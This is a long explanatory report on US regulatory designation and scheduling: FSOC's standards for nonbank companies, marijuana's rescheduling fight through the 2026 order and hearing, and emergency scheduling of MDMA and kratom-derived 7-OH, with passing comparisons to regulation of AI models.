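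The reason for a removal affects what should happen next. If the risk fell, somebody needs to check that it stays low. If the evidence improved, FSOC should apply the new evidence to similar companies. If only the standard changed, the removal is less secure, because a later council can restore the old standard without any new facts. FSOC could separate these reasons by running its new analysis on the old figures. If Prudential would also have passed on its 2012 figures, then its later changes were not necessary for its removal.

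### The standard after 2018

FSOC has since changed its standard openly, through guidance on how it applies section 113, whose wording allowed the change without a new law. Its March 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would restore most of the 2019 approach.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
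| Must FSOC try to deal with risky activities before it considers a company? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it weigh costs and benefits? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it assess the likelihood of distress? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much harm counts as a threat? | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

Under an activities-first approach, FSOC looks for risky practices across a whole market. If many investment funds bought long-term loans with money they had to repay overnight, FSOC would first ask the funds' regulator to limit the practice at all of them. Under a company-first approach, it could put the largest fund under Federal Reserve supervision and leave the fund's rivals alone. The 2026 proposal would let FSOC write to the responsible agency and set a deadline for a reply. FSOC would consider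 designating a company only if the agency could not or did not deal with the problem.

The proposal would also have FSOC consider whether regulation slows economic growth, and treat slower growth as a possible risk to financial stability. FSOC could then use its mandate to argue for fewer rules as well as more.

Under a new off-ramp, FSOC intends to identify steps, after a preliminary evaluation, that the company or its regulators could take to address the threat. A company like GE Capital could then learn before any designation that reducing its short-term borrowing might be enough to avoid it. This could reduce the risk sooner and spare both sides a lawsuit. But a company might make the changes, avoid designation and later reverse them, so FSOC would need to keep watching it.

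FSOC voted unanimously to publish the proposal for 45 days of comment, according to Dallas Express' *FSOC Unanimously Approves Proposed Guidance Easing Pressure On Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). It is unclear whether FSOC has finalized the guidance. In a July audit, the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026), a group of federal watchdogs, still described the revisions as proposed. FSOC discussed nonbank designations on 15 July. On 29 September it voted on its budget and earlier minutes, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which mentions no vote on the guidance.

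### A high bar or an unused power?

No nonbank company appears to be designated under section 113 today. As of March 2026, when American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* covered the proposal, FSOC had not designated one for over a decade. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight found that FSOC's designations committee had not met in five years, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that nobody had identified or selected a company for designation.

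Noreika argued for a high bar for designation in 2017 because it puts one company under costly rules that similar competitors escape. He also feared that wide discretion would favour firms with political connections. Kress cites Prudential's estimate that designation added $135 million a year to its compliance costs. CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the 2026 proposal on similar grounds, saying that FSOC should look at activities first "rather than single out individual firms". *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, a legal commentary, argues that the council's power needs strong limits because it tends to follow the president's party.

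Opponents think the limits would defeat the purpose of FSOC's designation power. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other advocacy groups joined, argues that the proposal would make it harder to designate companies that endanger financial stability. An activities-first approach also depends on another regulator having the authority and the will to act. A company could collapse while FSOC waited for other agencies, estimated the likelihood of failure and weighed the costs.

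The low number of designations doesn't settle the argument, because there may have been no company that deserved one. But the guidance can't be the whole explanation, because the committee set up to consider designations still did not meet after FSOC made designation easier in November 2023. FSOC's staff may have watched for dangerous companies in other ways.

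## Marijuana and the eight-factor drug scheduling test

Marijuana has been in the strictest category of US drug control since 1970, and most of it is still there, whereas FSOC's longest designation, Prudential's, lasted five years. Congress classified marijuana when it passed the Controlled Substances Act, which sorts drugs into five "schedules" according to their dangers and medical value. To move a drug between schedules, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) evaluates the science, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, runs the process and normally makes the decision.

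### The five schedules

To place a drug in a schedule, the government normally has to make three findings about it.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US? | Third finding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, most marijuana |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence | Cocaine, fentanyl, oxycodone |
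| III | Lower than in I and II | Yes | Abuse may lead to moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Benzodiazepines, tramadol |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Some codeine cough medicines |

Doctors can prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, but people can legally handle a Schedule I drug only for approved research. A business that sells drugs in Schedule I or II also loses most of its federal tax deductions. Suppose a marijuana company has $10 million in sales and spends $6 million on inventory and $3 million on rent and wages, leaving a profit of $1 million. It can subtract the cost of the inventory but not the rent and wages, so it pays the 21 percent corporate tax on $4 million, or $840,000. If marijuana were in Schedule III, the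 company would pay $210,000.

The table has no place for a drug with a low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. DEA has held that any drug of abuse without an accepted medical use belongs in Schedule I, although the D.C. Circuit doubted in 1977 that this followed automatically. On DEA's reading, a drug can't leave Schedule I until somebody shows that it has an accepted medical use, however low its potential for abuse.

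### The eight factors

Before making the findings, the government must consider eight factors listed in section 811(c) of title 21 of the US Code:

1. **Potential for abuse.** How likely are people to misuse the drug, in itself or compared with other drugs? The act doesn't define "abuse". DEA looks at whether users endanger themselves or others, whether supplies leak from legal channels, whether people take the drug without medical advice, and whether it resembles a drug that people already abuse.
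2. **Pharmacological effect.** What does it do to the brain and body?
3. **Scientific knowledge.** What do researchers know about it, including its chemistry?
4. **History and pattern of abuse.** Who has used it, how often, and is use rising?
5. **Scope, duration and significance of abuse.** How widespread and lasting is the problem, and how serious are the consequences?
6. **Risk to public health.** Does it cause overdoses, crashes or accidental poisonings, for example?
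7. **Dependence.** Do users develop cravings or withdrawal symptoms?
8. **Precursor status.** Is it a chemical from which somebody can directly make a drug that is already controlled?

The first, fourth, fifth and sixth factors mostly inform the finding on potential for abuse, and the second also contributes. The seventh informs the finding on dependence. The eighth rarely matters for a finished drug. As in FSOC's list of considerations for financial companies, the law assigns no weights and the factors overlap, so heavy use of a drug can count against it three or four times.

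None of the eight factors explicitly covers accepted medical use, although a drug can't leave Schedule I without one. HHS considers medical use under the third factor, scientific knowledge. The Controlled Substances Act does not specify how many doctors must accept a use or what evidence is required.

### Science at one agency, enforcement at another

Except when it uses a faster temporary route for emergencies, DEA must start by asking HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation of the substance and a recommended schedule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, does most of the analysis. If HHS recommends leaving the substance uncontrolled, DEA can't control it. Otherwise DEA proposes a rule and takes public comments. It must also offer a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears evidence and recommends a decision.

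HHS's findings on scientific and medical matters bind DEA, but the agencies have disagreed about the scope of that rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Health and Human Services Recommendation to Reschedule Marijuana* (2023), DEA told Congress in 2020 that FDA's recommendation was binding. But in April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind federal agencies, concluded that HHS's scientific findings bind DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, after which DEA owes them "significant deference". It also concluded that DEA may reject HHS's view on whether a drug has an accepted medical use.

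Marks, in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that law enforcement officials have taken over powers that Congress gave to health experts. DEA's record seems to contradict this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that DEA followed HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, as Hasse (2026) reported in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. But that count leaves out cases that stalled, and DEA can influence HHS's conclusions by defining the terms. For decades, for example, HHS judged marijuana by DEA's definition of medical use.

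Marks suggests that Congress could strengthen HHS's authority, or that HHS and DEA could agree in writing on their roles. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) reports that he doubts DEA would sign such an agreement, since the Office of Legal Counsel has already accepted DEA's view of its own authority.

### From the 1972 petition to the five-part test

In May 1972 NORML, a group that campaigns to legalise marijuana, petitioned the government to decontrol the drug or move it to Schedule V. The DEA's predecessor refused to consider the petition because it thought international treaties ruled out the change. The D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the government several times, and a full hearing on medical use did not begin until 1986.

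Francis Young, DEA's chief administrative law judge, recommended in September 1988 that marijuana be placed in Schedule II. He considered a medical use "accepted" if a significant minority of doctors accepted it, and he found that marijuana met this standard for several uses, including treating nausea caused by chemotherapy. DEA's administrator rejected the recommendation in December 1989 and applied stricter criteria, including whether the drug was generally available and whether many doctors used it.

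In 1991 the D.C. Circuit accepted that DEA could define the phrase but objected that a Schedule I drug could not meet some of these criteria. Doctors can't make wide use of a drug that the law forbids them to prescribe. DEA dropped those criteria and in 1992 adopted a five-part test, every part of which a drug must pass:

- Scientists know the drug's chemistry and can reproduce it.
- Adequate studies show that it is safe.
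- Adequate, well-controlled studies prove that it works.
- Qualified experts accept it.
- The scientific evidence is widely available.

The court upheld this version in 1994, 22 years after the petition. In 2013 it rejected another challenge, from patients and advocates who cited more than 200 published studies. DEA had replied that none was the kind of well-controlled trial its test required, and the court deferred to DEA's judgement.

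The five-part test is still partly circular. Schedule I makes large trials slower and more expensive, and the shortage of large trials then helps keep a drug in Schedule I. A drug can pass if a company runs the trials needed for FDA approval, but companies have little reason to spend that much on a plant anyone can grow.

### The health department's two-part test

In October 2022 President Biden asked for a new review of marijuana. On 29 August 2023 HHS recommended Schedule III, using a new two-part test of medical use. The test requires that licensed health professionals have widespread experience with the drug under programmes that their jurisdictions authorise, and that some credible scientific support exists for at least one of its medical uses under those programmes.

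DEA's older test resembles the standard for approving a new medicine, while HHS's newer one, like Judge Young's, starts from what doctors do. Marijuana's chemistry varies with the plant, the harvest and the processing. Even the *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (DEA, 2026), which argues for moving marijuana to Schedule III, accepts that the drug has no "consistent and reproducible chemical profile". Marijuana therefore fails the first part of DEA's older test, whatever the trials show, but that failure doesn't matter under HHS's.

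The government reached different conclusions in 2016 and 2023 largely because the test changed. In August 2016 DEA denied two petitions to reschedule marijuana. FDA had carried out the same eight-factor analysis and found that the drug still met the criteria for Schedule I (Houck, 2024, *Joint Basis for FDA/HHS Marijuana Rescheduling Recommendation Unveiled*). FDA's reviewers had found only 11 published trials good enough to include and judged these too limited to prove that marijuana worked.

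By 2023 there was more evidence, including a 2017 review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. But much of the evidence still showed small or uncertain benefits, and HHS did not say that marijuana now passed the five-part test. Marijuana might well have passed the two-part test in 2016, because about half the states already had medical programmes by then.

But the new test can't explain the whole reversal. Schedule I also requires a high potential for abuse. The government found in 2016 that marijuana met this requirement, but HHS later found that its potential for abuse was lower than that of drugs in Schedules I and II.

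The Office of Legal Counsel decided in 2024 that DEA's test was "impermissibly narrow" because it ignored widespread medical practice that states allowed. In the office's view, a drug could have an "accepted" use without being ready for FDA approval. This is a natural reading of the word, and it lets regulators take decades of experience into account. But a practice can spread before anyone knows whether it works. California's medical marijuana programme, the first, began with a public vote in 1996. The requirement for "some credible scientific support" is meant to guard against this, but it is easy to meet.

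### What the 2023 analysis found

HHS counted more than 30,000 health professionals authorised to recommend marijuana to over six million patients. It identified at least 15 conditions that state programmes covered. FDA examined the evidence for seven and found enough support for three: pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea and vomiting, usually from chemotherapy.

FDA had the most evidence on pain. It considered 39 randomised trials and eight observational studies, but set aside most of the observational studies because of bias. It found a small benefit overall, with stronger results for pain caused by nerve damage. A University of Florida review described the results on pain as inconclusive or mixed, while the National Academies had found "substantial evidence" of a benefit. FDA also looked at anxiety but did not find enough support for using marijuana to treat it.

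To judge the potential for abuse, HHS compared marijuana with other drugs. One measure came from calls to US poison centres about the abuse of a single drug. DEA's brief gives the share of these cases that had serious medical outcomes:

| Drug | Schedule | Cases with serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit fentanyl | II | 81% |
| Heroin | I | 79% |
| Oxycodone | II | 70% |
| Ketamine | III | 64% |
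| Tramadol | IV | 62% |
| Cocaine | II | 59% |
| Hydrocodone | II | 44% |
| Marijuana | I | 41% |
| Benzodiazepines | IV | 32% |
| Alcohol | Not scheduled | 31% |
| Zolpidem (a sleeping pill) | IV | 27% |

Marijuana looks out of place in Schedule I, and tramadol looks just as out of place in Schedule IV. HHS acknowledged that its rankings often didn't match the schedules, partly because the drugs differ in who uses them and how. These figures also cover only people who became ill or worried enough for somebody to call. HHS therefore relied on the pattern across many measures instead of a cut-off on any one.

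Marijuana appeared less harmful than the drugs in Schedules I and II on most of the other measures. Poison centres received 70 to 75 marijuana cases per million users, compared with 7,201 for heroin. In a 2021 survey, 24 percent of people who had used marijuana but no other illicit drug in the past year had a substance use disorder, and more than half of those cases were mild. The share with a disorder was 81 percent for heroin, 30 percent for cocaine and 17 percent for alcohol. Withdrawal from marijuana usually peaked within six days and was about as severe as withdrawal from tobacco.

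The weak point in HHS's case was how many people used marijuana, and how often. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of people aged 12 and over who had used it in the past year rose from 14 to 18 percent. In the 2022 survey, 30 percent of nonmedical users used it on at least 20 days a month.

HHS gave more weight to how badly the typical user fared than to the total harm. Suppose drug A has 50 million users and seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them, while drug B has 1 million users and seriously harms 1 in 500. Drug A harms 5,000 people and drug B only 2,000, but each user of drug B runs 20 times the risk. The act doesn't specify which of these shows a higher "potential for abuse". The fifth factor includes the scope of abuse, which gives some support to counting the total. HHS's choice is still reasonable, since otherwise a fairly mild drug could end up in a strict schedule merely because it was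 popular.

### The 2024 proposal and the halted hearing

On 21 May 2024, the Justice Department proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III. Ohio State University's *Federal Marijuana Reform Timeline* (2026) records more than 42,000 public comments on the proposal. More than 160 people and organisations asked to take part in a hearing, and the DEA's administrator chose 25.

The hearing stalled before any witness testified on the science. Groups that supported rescheduling accused DEA officials of working with witnesses who opposed it, according to The Marijuana Herald's *DEA Judge Urges Broader Participation in Marijuana Rescheduling Appeal Process* (2025). If true, DEA was undermining a proposal it was supposed to defend. On 13 January 2025 the judge, John Mulrooney, paused the case so the groups could appeal to DEA's administrator, and it was still paused when Mulrooney retired.

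In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to finish the process as quickly as the law allowed. In April 2026 the department cancelled the old hearing and announced a new one. On the same day it used a separate power to move part of the marijuana market to Schedule III immediately.

### The April 2026 order

The order covers marijuana in FDA-approved medicines and marijuana that a company handles under a state medical licence. All other marijuana stays in Schedule I, including everything sold for recreation. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) notes that the first category seems to apply only to medicines the FDA may approve in future, because earlier orders had already moved the existing ones out of Schedule I. The immediate effect was therefore on state-licensed businesses.

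DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) bases its legal argument on a 1961 treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. Under section 811(d)(1), the usual findings and procedures don't apply if such a treaty requires the United States to control a drug. The Attorney General must instead put the drug in the schedule "he deems most appropriate" for meeting the treaty's requirements.

The argument has four steps. First, the convention requires countries to control cannabis, so section 811(d)(1) applies. Second, Schedule III meets most of the convention's requirements, and DEA can meet the others by adding import permits and production quotas. Third, because more than one schedule would satisfy the convention, the Attorney General may choose among them, and Schedule III is closest to HHS's recommendation. Fourth, the convention allows only medical and scientific use, so the order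 covers only medical channels.

The same plant can therefore be in two schedules. If a shop with both kinds of state licence fills two jars from one harvest, the jar it sells to a registered patient is in Schedule III and the jar it sells to a recreational customer is in Schedule I. Saul Ewing's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026) advises such businesses to keep separate operations and records.

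The government had put different forms of the same substance in different schedules before. THC, the main intoxicating chemical in marijuana, stayed in Schedule I while approved medicines containing a synthetic version moved to less restrictive schedules. In 2018 DEA used the treaty power to put approved medicines made from cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in the plant, in Schedule V. But in those cases FDA had tested a specific product, whereas the 2026 order relies on the seller's licence, and states have different rules on growing and testing marijuana.

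There is a good argument for splitting a substance by supply channel, because harm depends on who gets a drug and under what supervision as well as on its chemistry. Anthropic applies the same idea by offering one underlying model as Fable to the public and as Mythos to approved organisations. But the split works only if the channels stay separate. If patients resell their marijuana, or doctors approve anyone who asks, the licence is a poor guide to the risk.

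The order doesn't make medical marijuana fully legal. Businesses must register with the DEA, and they might still violate the separate law against selling unapproved medicines across state lines. Recreational sales would remain a federal crime even if all marijuana moved to Schedule III.

### The petitions against the order

Opponents filed three petitions in May 2026, and the D.C. Circuit is hearing them together. The petitioners include the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, a drug-testing trade association, the states of Nebraska and Indiana, a pharmaceutical company and two doctors. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) summarises their arguments.

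The petitioners' best argument seems to rest on the same court's 1977 ruling in NORML's case. The court held that the treaty power has a "limited purpose", and the petitioners read this as barring the government from using that power to move marijuana below Schedule II unless the treaty requires it. The Justice Department was using the treaty power to relax controls, although officials had cited treaties in 1972 as a reason not to consider relaxing them.

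The department replies that the 1977 court relied on the law's history instead of its plain text. It adds that the court was mainly protecting HHS's role, and that HHS has now given its recommendation. This answers only part of the objection, because the ordinary process also requires a hearing and the department issued the order without one. A three-judge panel will normally follow the court's earlier ruling unless it can distinguish the two cases.

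The petitioners also object that the order creates a "hybrid" schedule, with Schedule III status but some of the controls of Schedules I and II. They also claim that the order violates equal protection by treating chemically identical products differently, but this argument looks weaker. Courts usually accept a distinction between businesses if the government has a rational reason for it, and the treaty's limit to medical use is such a reason.

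On 9 September the court refused to suspend the order during the case, writing that the petitioners had not met the "stringent requirements" for a suspension (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The refusal left open whether the order is lawful. The opponents filed a further brief on 24 November (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*), and the court does not appear to have decided the case. If it cancels the order, state-licensed medical marijuana could return to Schedule I.

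Marijuana companies have sued too, over the conditions of the new status. In late October DEA issued guidance for medical businesses seeking registration. DEA said the guidance "changed nothing", but the companies said it imposed new restrictions. In November a federal appeals court blocked DEA from enforcing the restrictions, according to Angell (2026) in *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*.

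### The 2026 hearing

The new hearing, on whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III, ran from 29 June to 15 July 2026 before Derek Julius, DEA's chief administrative law judge. DEA admitted seven outside parties, all opposed to the change. It turned away at least some supporters because, under its rules, only people whom a proposal would harm can take part. NORML replied that the proposal did harm it, since it wanted marijuana removed from the schedules altogether, but Julius declined to revisit DEA's choices.

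The rule has some logic, because the government was already arguing for Schedule III and had the burden of proof. But NOTUS's *The DEA Makes the Case to Take It Easy on Marijuana* counted only two witnesses for the government, an FDA official and a pain doctor, and 13 against. Patients and companies with direct experience of state programmes had no party of their own to present evidence.

The opponents argued that the five-part test should still apply. According to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*, DEA's lawyers answered that the Office of Legal Counsel had already rejected that test and that the hearing was not the place to challenge HHS's new one. The parties could therefore argue about the evidence for weeks without settling which test applied, the question most likely to decide the outcome.

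A court could settle how to define accepted medical use. The 1991 and 1994 rulings let DEA choose any reasonable definition, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way and to find the best reading of a law themselves. A future court might therefore adopt DEA's old test, HHS's new one or something in between, though it would still give considerable weight to the agencies' scientific findings.

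Some of the evidence at the hearing helped both sides. Two of the opponents' experts acknowledged that marijuana has some therapeutic benefit for pain, although one called the science weak and the other worried about dosing and quality. The opponents' closing brief cited DEA's own pharmacologist 25 times (Hasse, 2026, *Marijuana Rescheduling*).

Julius paused the case on 29 September to consider the Government Accountability Office's report, which had found gaps in how DEA and HHS divide their scheduling work but made no finding about marijuana. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written arguments, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The parties filed their final briefs by 6 November, as Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*.

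Julius does not appear to have published a recommendation by early December. He can recommend Schedule III, Schedule II or no change, according to MJBizDaily's *What can the cannabis industry expect from the DEA marijuana rescheduling hearings?* (2026). The Justice Department and DEA can ignore his advice, and they have no deadline for deciding. DEA took almost 16 months to reject Judge Young's 1988 recommendation.

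## Emergency drug scheduling: MDMA and kratom

The ordinary scheduling process, with eight factors and a hearing, can take years. In an emergency, DEA can put a drug in Schedule I within weeks. It used this power in 1985 on MDMA (ecstasy), a party drug, and tried to use it in 2016 on kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. Courts rejected DEA's reasoning or procedure on MDMA more than once, but DEA returned the drug to Schedule I. DEA dropped the kratom plan after six weeks, and no court ruled on it.

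### How a temporary order works

Congress created the emergency power in 1984 to deal with "designer drugs". Chemists would alter a controlled drug just enough that the law no longer covered it, then sell the new version during the 6 to 12 months the government typically needed to schedule it. Section 811(h) of title 21 lets DEA schedule a drug before finishing the usual process if doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

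DEA has to consider only three of the eight factors:

- the drug's history and current pattern of abuse;
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse;
- the risk to public health.

An emergency scheduling decision can leave out how the drug works, what scientists know about it and whether it causes dependence. This is sensible for a drug that nobody has studied, but these factors are also the most likely to show that a drug is mild or useful.

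DEA must notify HHS and publish its plan at least 30 days before it issues an order. It has to consider HHS's comments but doesn't need HHS to agree, and it doesn't have to hold a hearing. The emergency power covers only unscheduled drugs that the FDA has neither approved nor exempted for research. Schedule I is the only option, so even a drug that will eventually belong in Schedule III has to start in the strictest category.

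A temporary order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it by one year if it has begun the permanent process. For example, DEA put CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic cannabinoid, in Schedule I in December 2023 and later extended the order to 12 December 2026 (DEA, 2025). The order lapses if DEA has no permanent rule by the deadline, so an agency that wants to keep the control has to produce better evidence in time. The export order against Anthropic set no such deadline.

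### Challenging an order in court

Section 811(h) bars courts from directly reviewing a temporary order. The Supreme Court considered whether this was constitutional in *Touby v. United States* (1991). DEA agents had found a working drug laboratory in Daniel and Lyrissa Touby's home while a stimulant called Euphoria was in Schedule I under a temporary order. The Toubys argued that Congress had let the Attorney General create crimes without proper limits or a check by the courts.

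The justices unanimously upheld the convictions. They found that the "imminent hazard" standard, the three factors and the notice requirement placed enough limits on the Attorney General. They also reasoned that the law only postponed court review. Anyone harmed by a later permanent rule could challenge it in an appeals court, and anyone prosecuted under the temporary order could argue in their defence that the order was invalid. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that he considered this defence essential to the result.

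A shopkeeper who thinks an order is wrong can therefore either stop selling the product and wait for a permanent rule, or keep selling it and risk prison for the chance to argue before a judge. The Court expected the wait to last 18 months at most, but Congress doubled the limit to three years in 2012. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders against AI models would also be exempt from ordinary court review, but only for 45 days.

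*Touby* also appears to require more of DEA than the agency now accepts. The Supreme Court stated, and the government agreed, that a temporary order requires the usual Schedule I findings, including that the drug has no accepted medical use. In an August 2026 order, DEA wrote that section 811(h) does not require it to consider medical use. It still found no evidence of medical use, so the disagreement did not change the outcome in that case. It could matter for a drug already used by some doctors, as MDMA was in 1985.

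### MDMA's route into Schedule I

In the early 1980s some psychiatrists gave MDMA to patients during therapy. DEA began the ordinary scheduling process in January 1984 by drafting a recommendation for Schedule I, which it sent to HHS for a scientific evaluation. The later appeals ruling, *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Coffin, 1987), describes how little HHS did. An FDA official searched the agency's files, found nothing about MDMA and reviewed DEA's own document. HHS then corrected some typographical errors and agreed with the recommendation.

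Opponents asked for a hearing. As the hearing began in mid-1985, DEA announced that it would immediately put MDMA in Schedule I under its new emergency power. It cited the drug's spreading use, which publicity about the hearing had encouraged, and a study that found brain changes in rats given large, repeated doses of MDA, a close chemical relative.

Two federal appeals courts rejected the emergency order on procedural grounds in criminal cases in 1987, according to *United States v. Franz* (1993), a ruling by a Florida court. The defendants had used a kind of defence that the Supreme Court endorsed in 1991. But a permanent rule had already replaced the order by 1987, so their success did little for anyone who had obeyed it.

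Francis Young, a DEA administrative law judge, heard 33 witnesses on MDMA. In May 1986 he concluded that it met none of the three requirements for Schedule I and recommended Schedule III. DEA's lawyers objected that he had found an accepted medical use based on "a few psychiatrists". DEA's side also accused him of bias. The agency's administrator struck that accusation from the record but still rejected the recommendation, according to *Introduction to the Legal Records of the DEA Administrative Law Judge Hearings* by MAPS, a group that promotes research on psychedelics.

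The administrator reasoned that a drug had an accepted medical use only if the FDA had approved it for sale. MDMA had no approval, so it went into Schedule I permanently in November 1986.

### What the Grinspoon ruling corrected

Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Boston. In September 1987 the court ruled that FDA approval is enough to establish an accepted medical use, but that a lack of approval doesn't prove there is none.

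Coffin, who wrote the opinion, gave several reasons. The FDA can reject an application because it lacks patent information or because the label is misleading, and neither concerns whether the drug works. It also can't approve a drug that nobody submits, and no company had a commercial reason to submit MDMA because none could patent it. If a missing approval were enough to establish two of the three Schedule I findings, the hearing that Congress required on them would be pointless. Congress had mentioned FDA approval in the emergency power, but the court took this as a sign that relying on approval was a shortcut for emergencies only.

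The court let stand DEA's finding that MDMA had a high potential for abuse. Grinspoon argued that DEA had never defined "high" and should have compared actual street use of MDMA with that of other drugs. The court instead allowed DEA to infer the potential for abuse from MDMA's similarity to other drugs. MDMA resembled MDA, already in Schedule I, in structure and effects, and rats trained to recognise amphetamine responded to MDMA as if it were amphetamine. The legal standard required only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept DEA's conclusion, even if another might not.

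The court also declined to adopt Grinspoon's own test, which would have relied on the medical community's opinion. It could not tell what Congress had meant by "accepted", so it told DEA to find a new definition.

The ruling took MDMA out of Schedule I on 22 December 1987. DEA put it back on 23 March 1988, after applying new criteria to the evidence it already had. MDMA failed these criteria, which included scientific trials in humans, general availability, and use by a substantial share of doctors. DEA used the same criteria against marijuana in 1989 and later had to drop some of them.

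People who sold MDMA during those three months might still have been open to prosecution. A 1986 law applies Schedule I controls to close chemical relatives of controlled drugs if they are meant for human consumption, and the court in *Franz* considered whether the law covered MDMA.

Grinspoon won on the definition of medical use, but the DEA then wrote the next definition, which helps explain why MDMA stayed in Schedule I. The evidence was also weak. Treatment by a few psychiatrists working on their own initiative would probably not have met even the looser test that HHS adopted for marijuana in 2023.

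### Why DEA withdrew its plan for kratom

Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and a sedative in larger ones. Many Americans take it for pain or to cope with opioid withdrawal. Its best-studied active chemicals are mitragynine and the more potent 7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH, which occurs in the leaf only in small amounts.

DEA told HHS in May 2016 that it planned to put two chemicals in kratom in Schedule I temporarily, and HHS replied 12 days later that it had no objection. On 31 August, DEA published a notice of intent that would have covered the plant as well. DEA reported in the notice that calls to poison centres about kratom had risen from 26 in 2010 to 263 in 2015. Officials had seized or were holding enough kratom for more than 12 million doses.

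The notice also listed 30 deaths. Nine were in Sweden and involved a product called Krypton, which contained another opioid besides kratom. Calls to poison centres did increase, but 263 a year is not many if people were taking millions of doses, as the size of the shipments suggests.

DEA also found it "especially concerning" that people were using kratom in place of other opioids. This could equally be an argument against a ban, since someone who has replaced heroin with kratom may return to a more dangerous drug if they can't get kratom. The three emergency factors don't require DEA to compare a drug with what its users would otherwise take, so they largely leave out marginal risk.

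Kratom users protested and petitioned the White House, which replied that it had no role in scheduling decisions (We the People, *Please do not make kratom Schedule I substance*). Members of Congress also objected (Long, 2016, *DEA Backpedals on Plan to Outlaw Botanical Kratom*). On 13 October the DEA withdrew its notice of intent, invited public comments until 1 December and asked the FDA to speed up a full scientific evaluation (Federal Register, 2016, *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine*).

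Palmer (2016), in *Ut Oh … Not So Fast … DEA Withdraws Notice of Intent*, a post on a food and drug law blog, called the withdrawal "unprecedented in recent memory". The law did not require DEA to listen to the public, but kratom had enough organised users to make it listen anyway. A newly invented chemical would not have such users.

HHS finished its evaluation in October 2017 and recommended Schedule I for both chemicals. In August 2018 Brett Giroir, the department's assistant secretary for health, withdrew the recommendation. He judged the evidence too weak and warned that a ban could push users towards deadlier opioids, discourage them from talking to their doctors and hinder research. In a little over two years, HHS had raised no objection to control, then recommended it, then opposed it, so its quick reply in 2016 was evidently a weak check.

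### The current rules on kratom and 7-OH

The kratom plant is still not a federally controlled substance. The FDA maintains that nobody may lawfully market it as a drug, dietary supplement or food additive, and some states have their own restrictions. DEA has instead turned its attention to concentrated 7-OH, which shops sell as tablets, gummies and drinks.

There is a good scientific reason to treat 7-OH differently from kratom leaf. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) cites the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which reports that 7-OH can slow breathing, the effect that makes opioid overdoses deadly. Researchers have not found this effect with kratom leaf or mitragynine.

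On 1 July 2026, DEA (2026) announced plans to put 7-OH above a threshold in Schedule I, along with three related opioids. It proposed a threshold of 0.05 percent for plant material. HHS accepted public comments on the threshold until 10 September, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

In August, DEA controlled the three relatives at any concentration. One of them, MGM-16, was not yet on the consumer market, but DEA had found a vendor listing it for future sale. DEA acted early to stop manufacturers from switching to MGM-16 once the others were illegal.

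DEA changed course in October after new advice from HHS. It issued fresh notices to separate concentrated products more clearly from ordinary kratom, as Diaz (2026), in *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids*, reported. The resulting order covers 7-OH and one of the relatives, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), according to an EconoTimes report of 5 December. It was due to take effect on 9 December 2026 and expire two years later. A product falls under it in either of two cases:

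- It contains more than 1 milligram of 7-OH and MGPI combined per gram, or per millilitre if it is liquid.
- It contains less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and MGPI combined.

The second rule makes the first harder to evade. Suppose a manufacturer puts 15 milligrams of 7-OH in a 30-gram sweet. The concentration is 0.5 milligrams per gram, half the limit. But unless the sweet also contains at least 1,500 milligrams of mitragynine, it fails the ratio test and is illegal.

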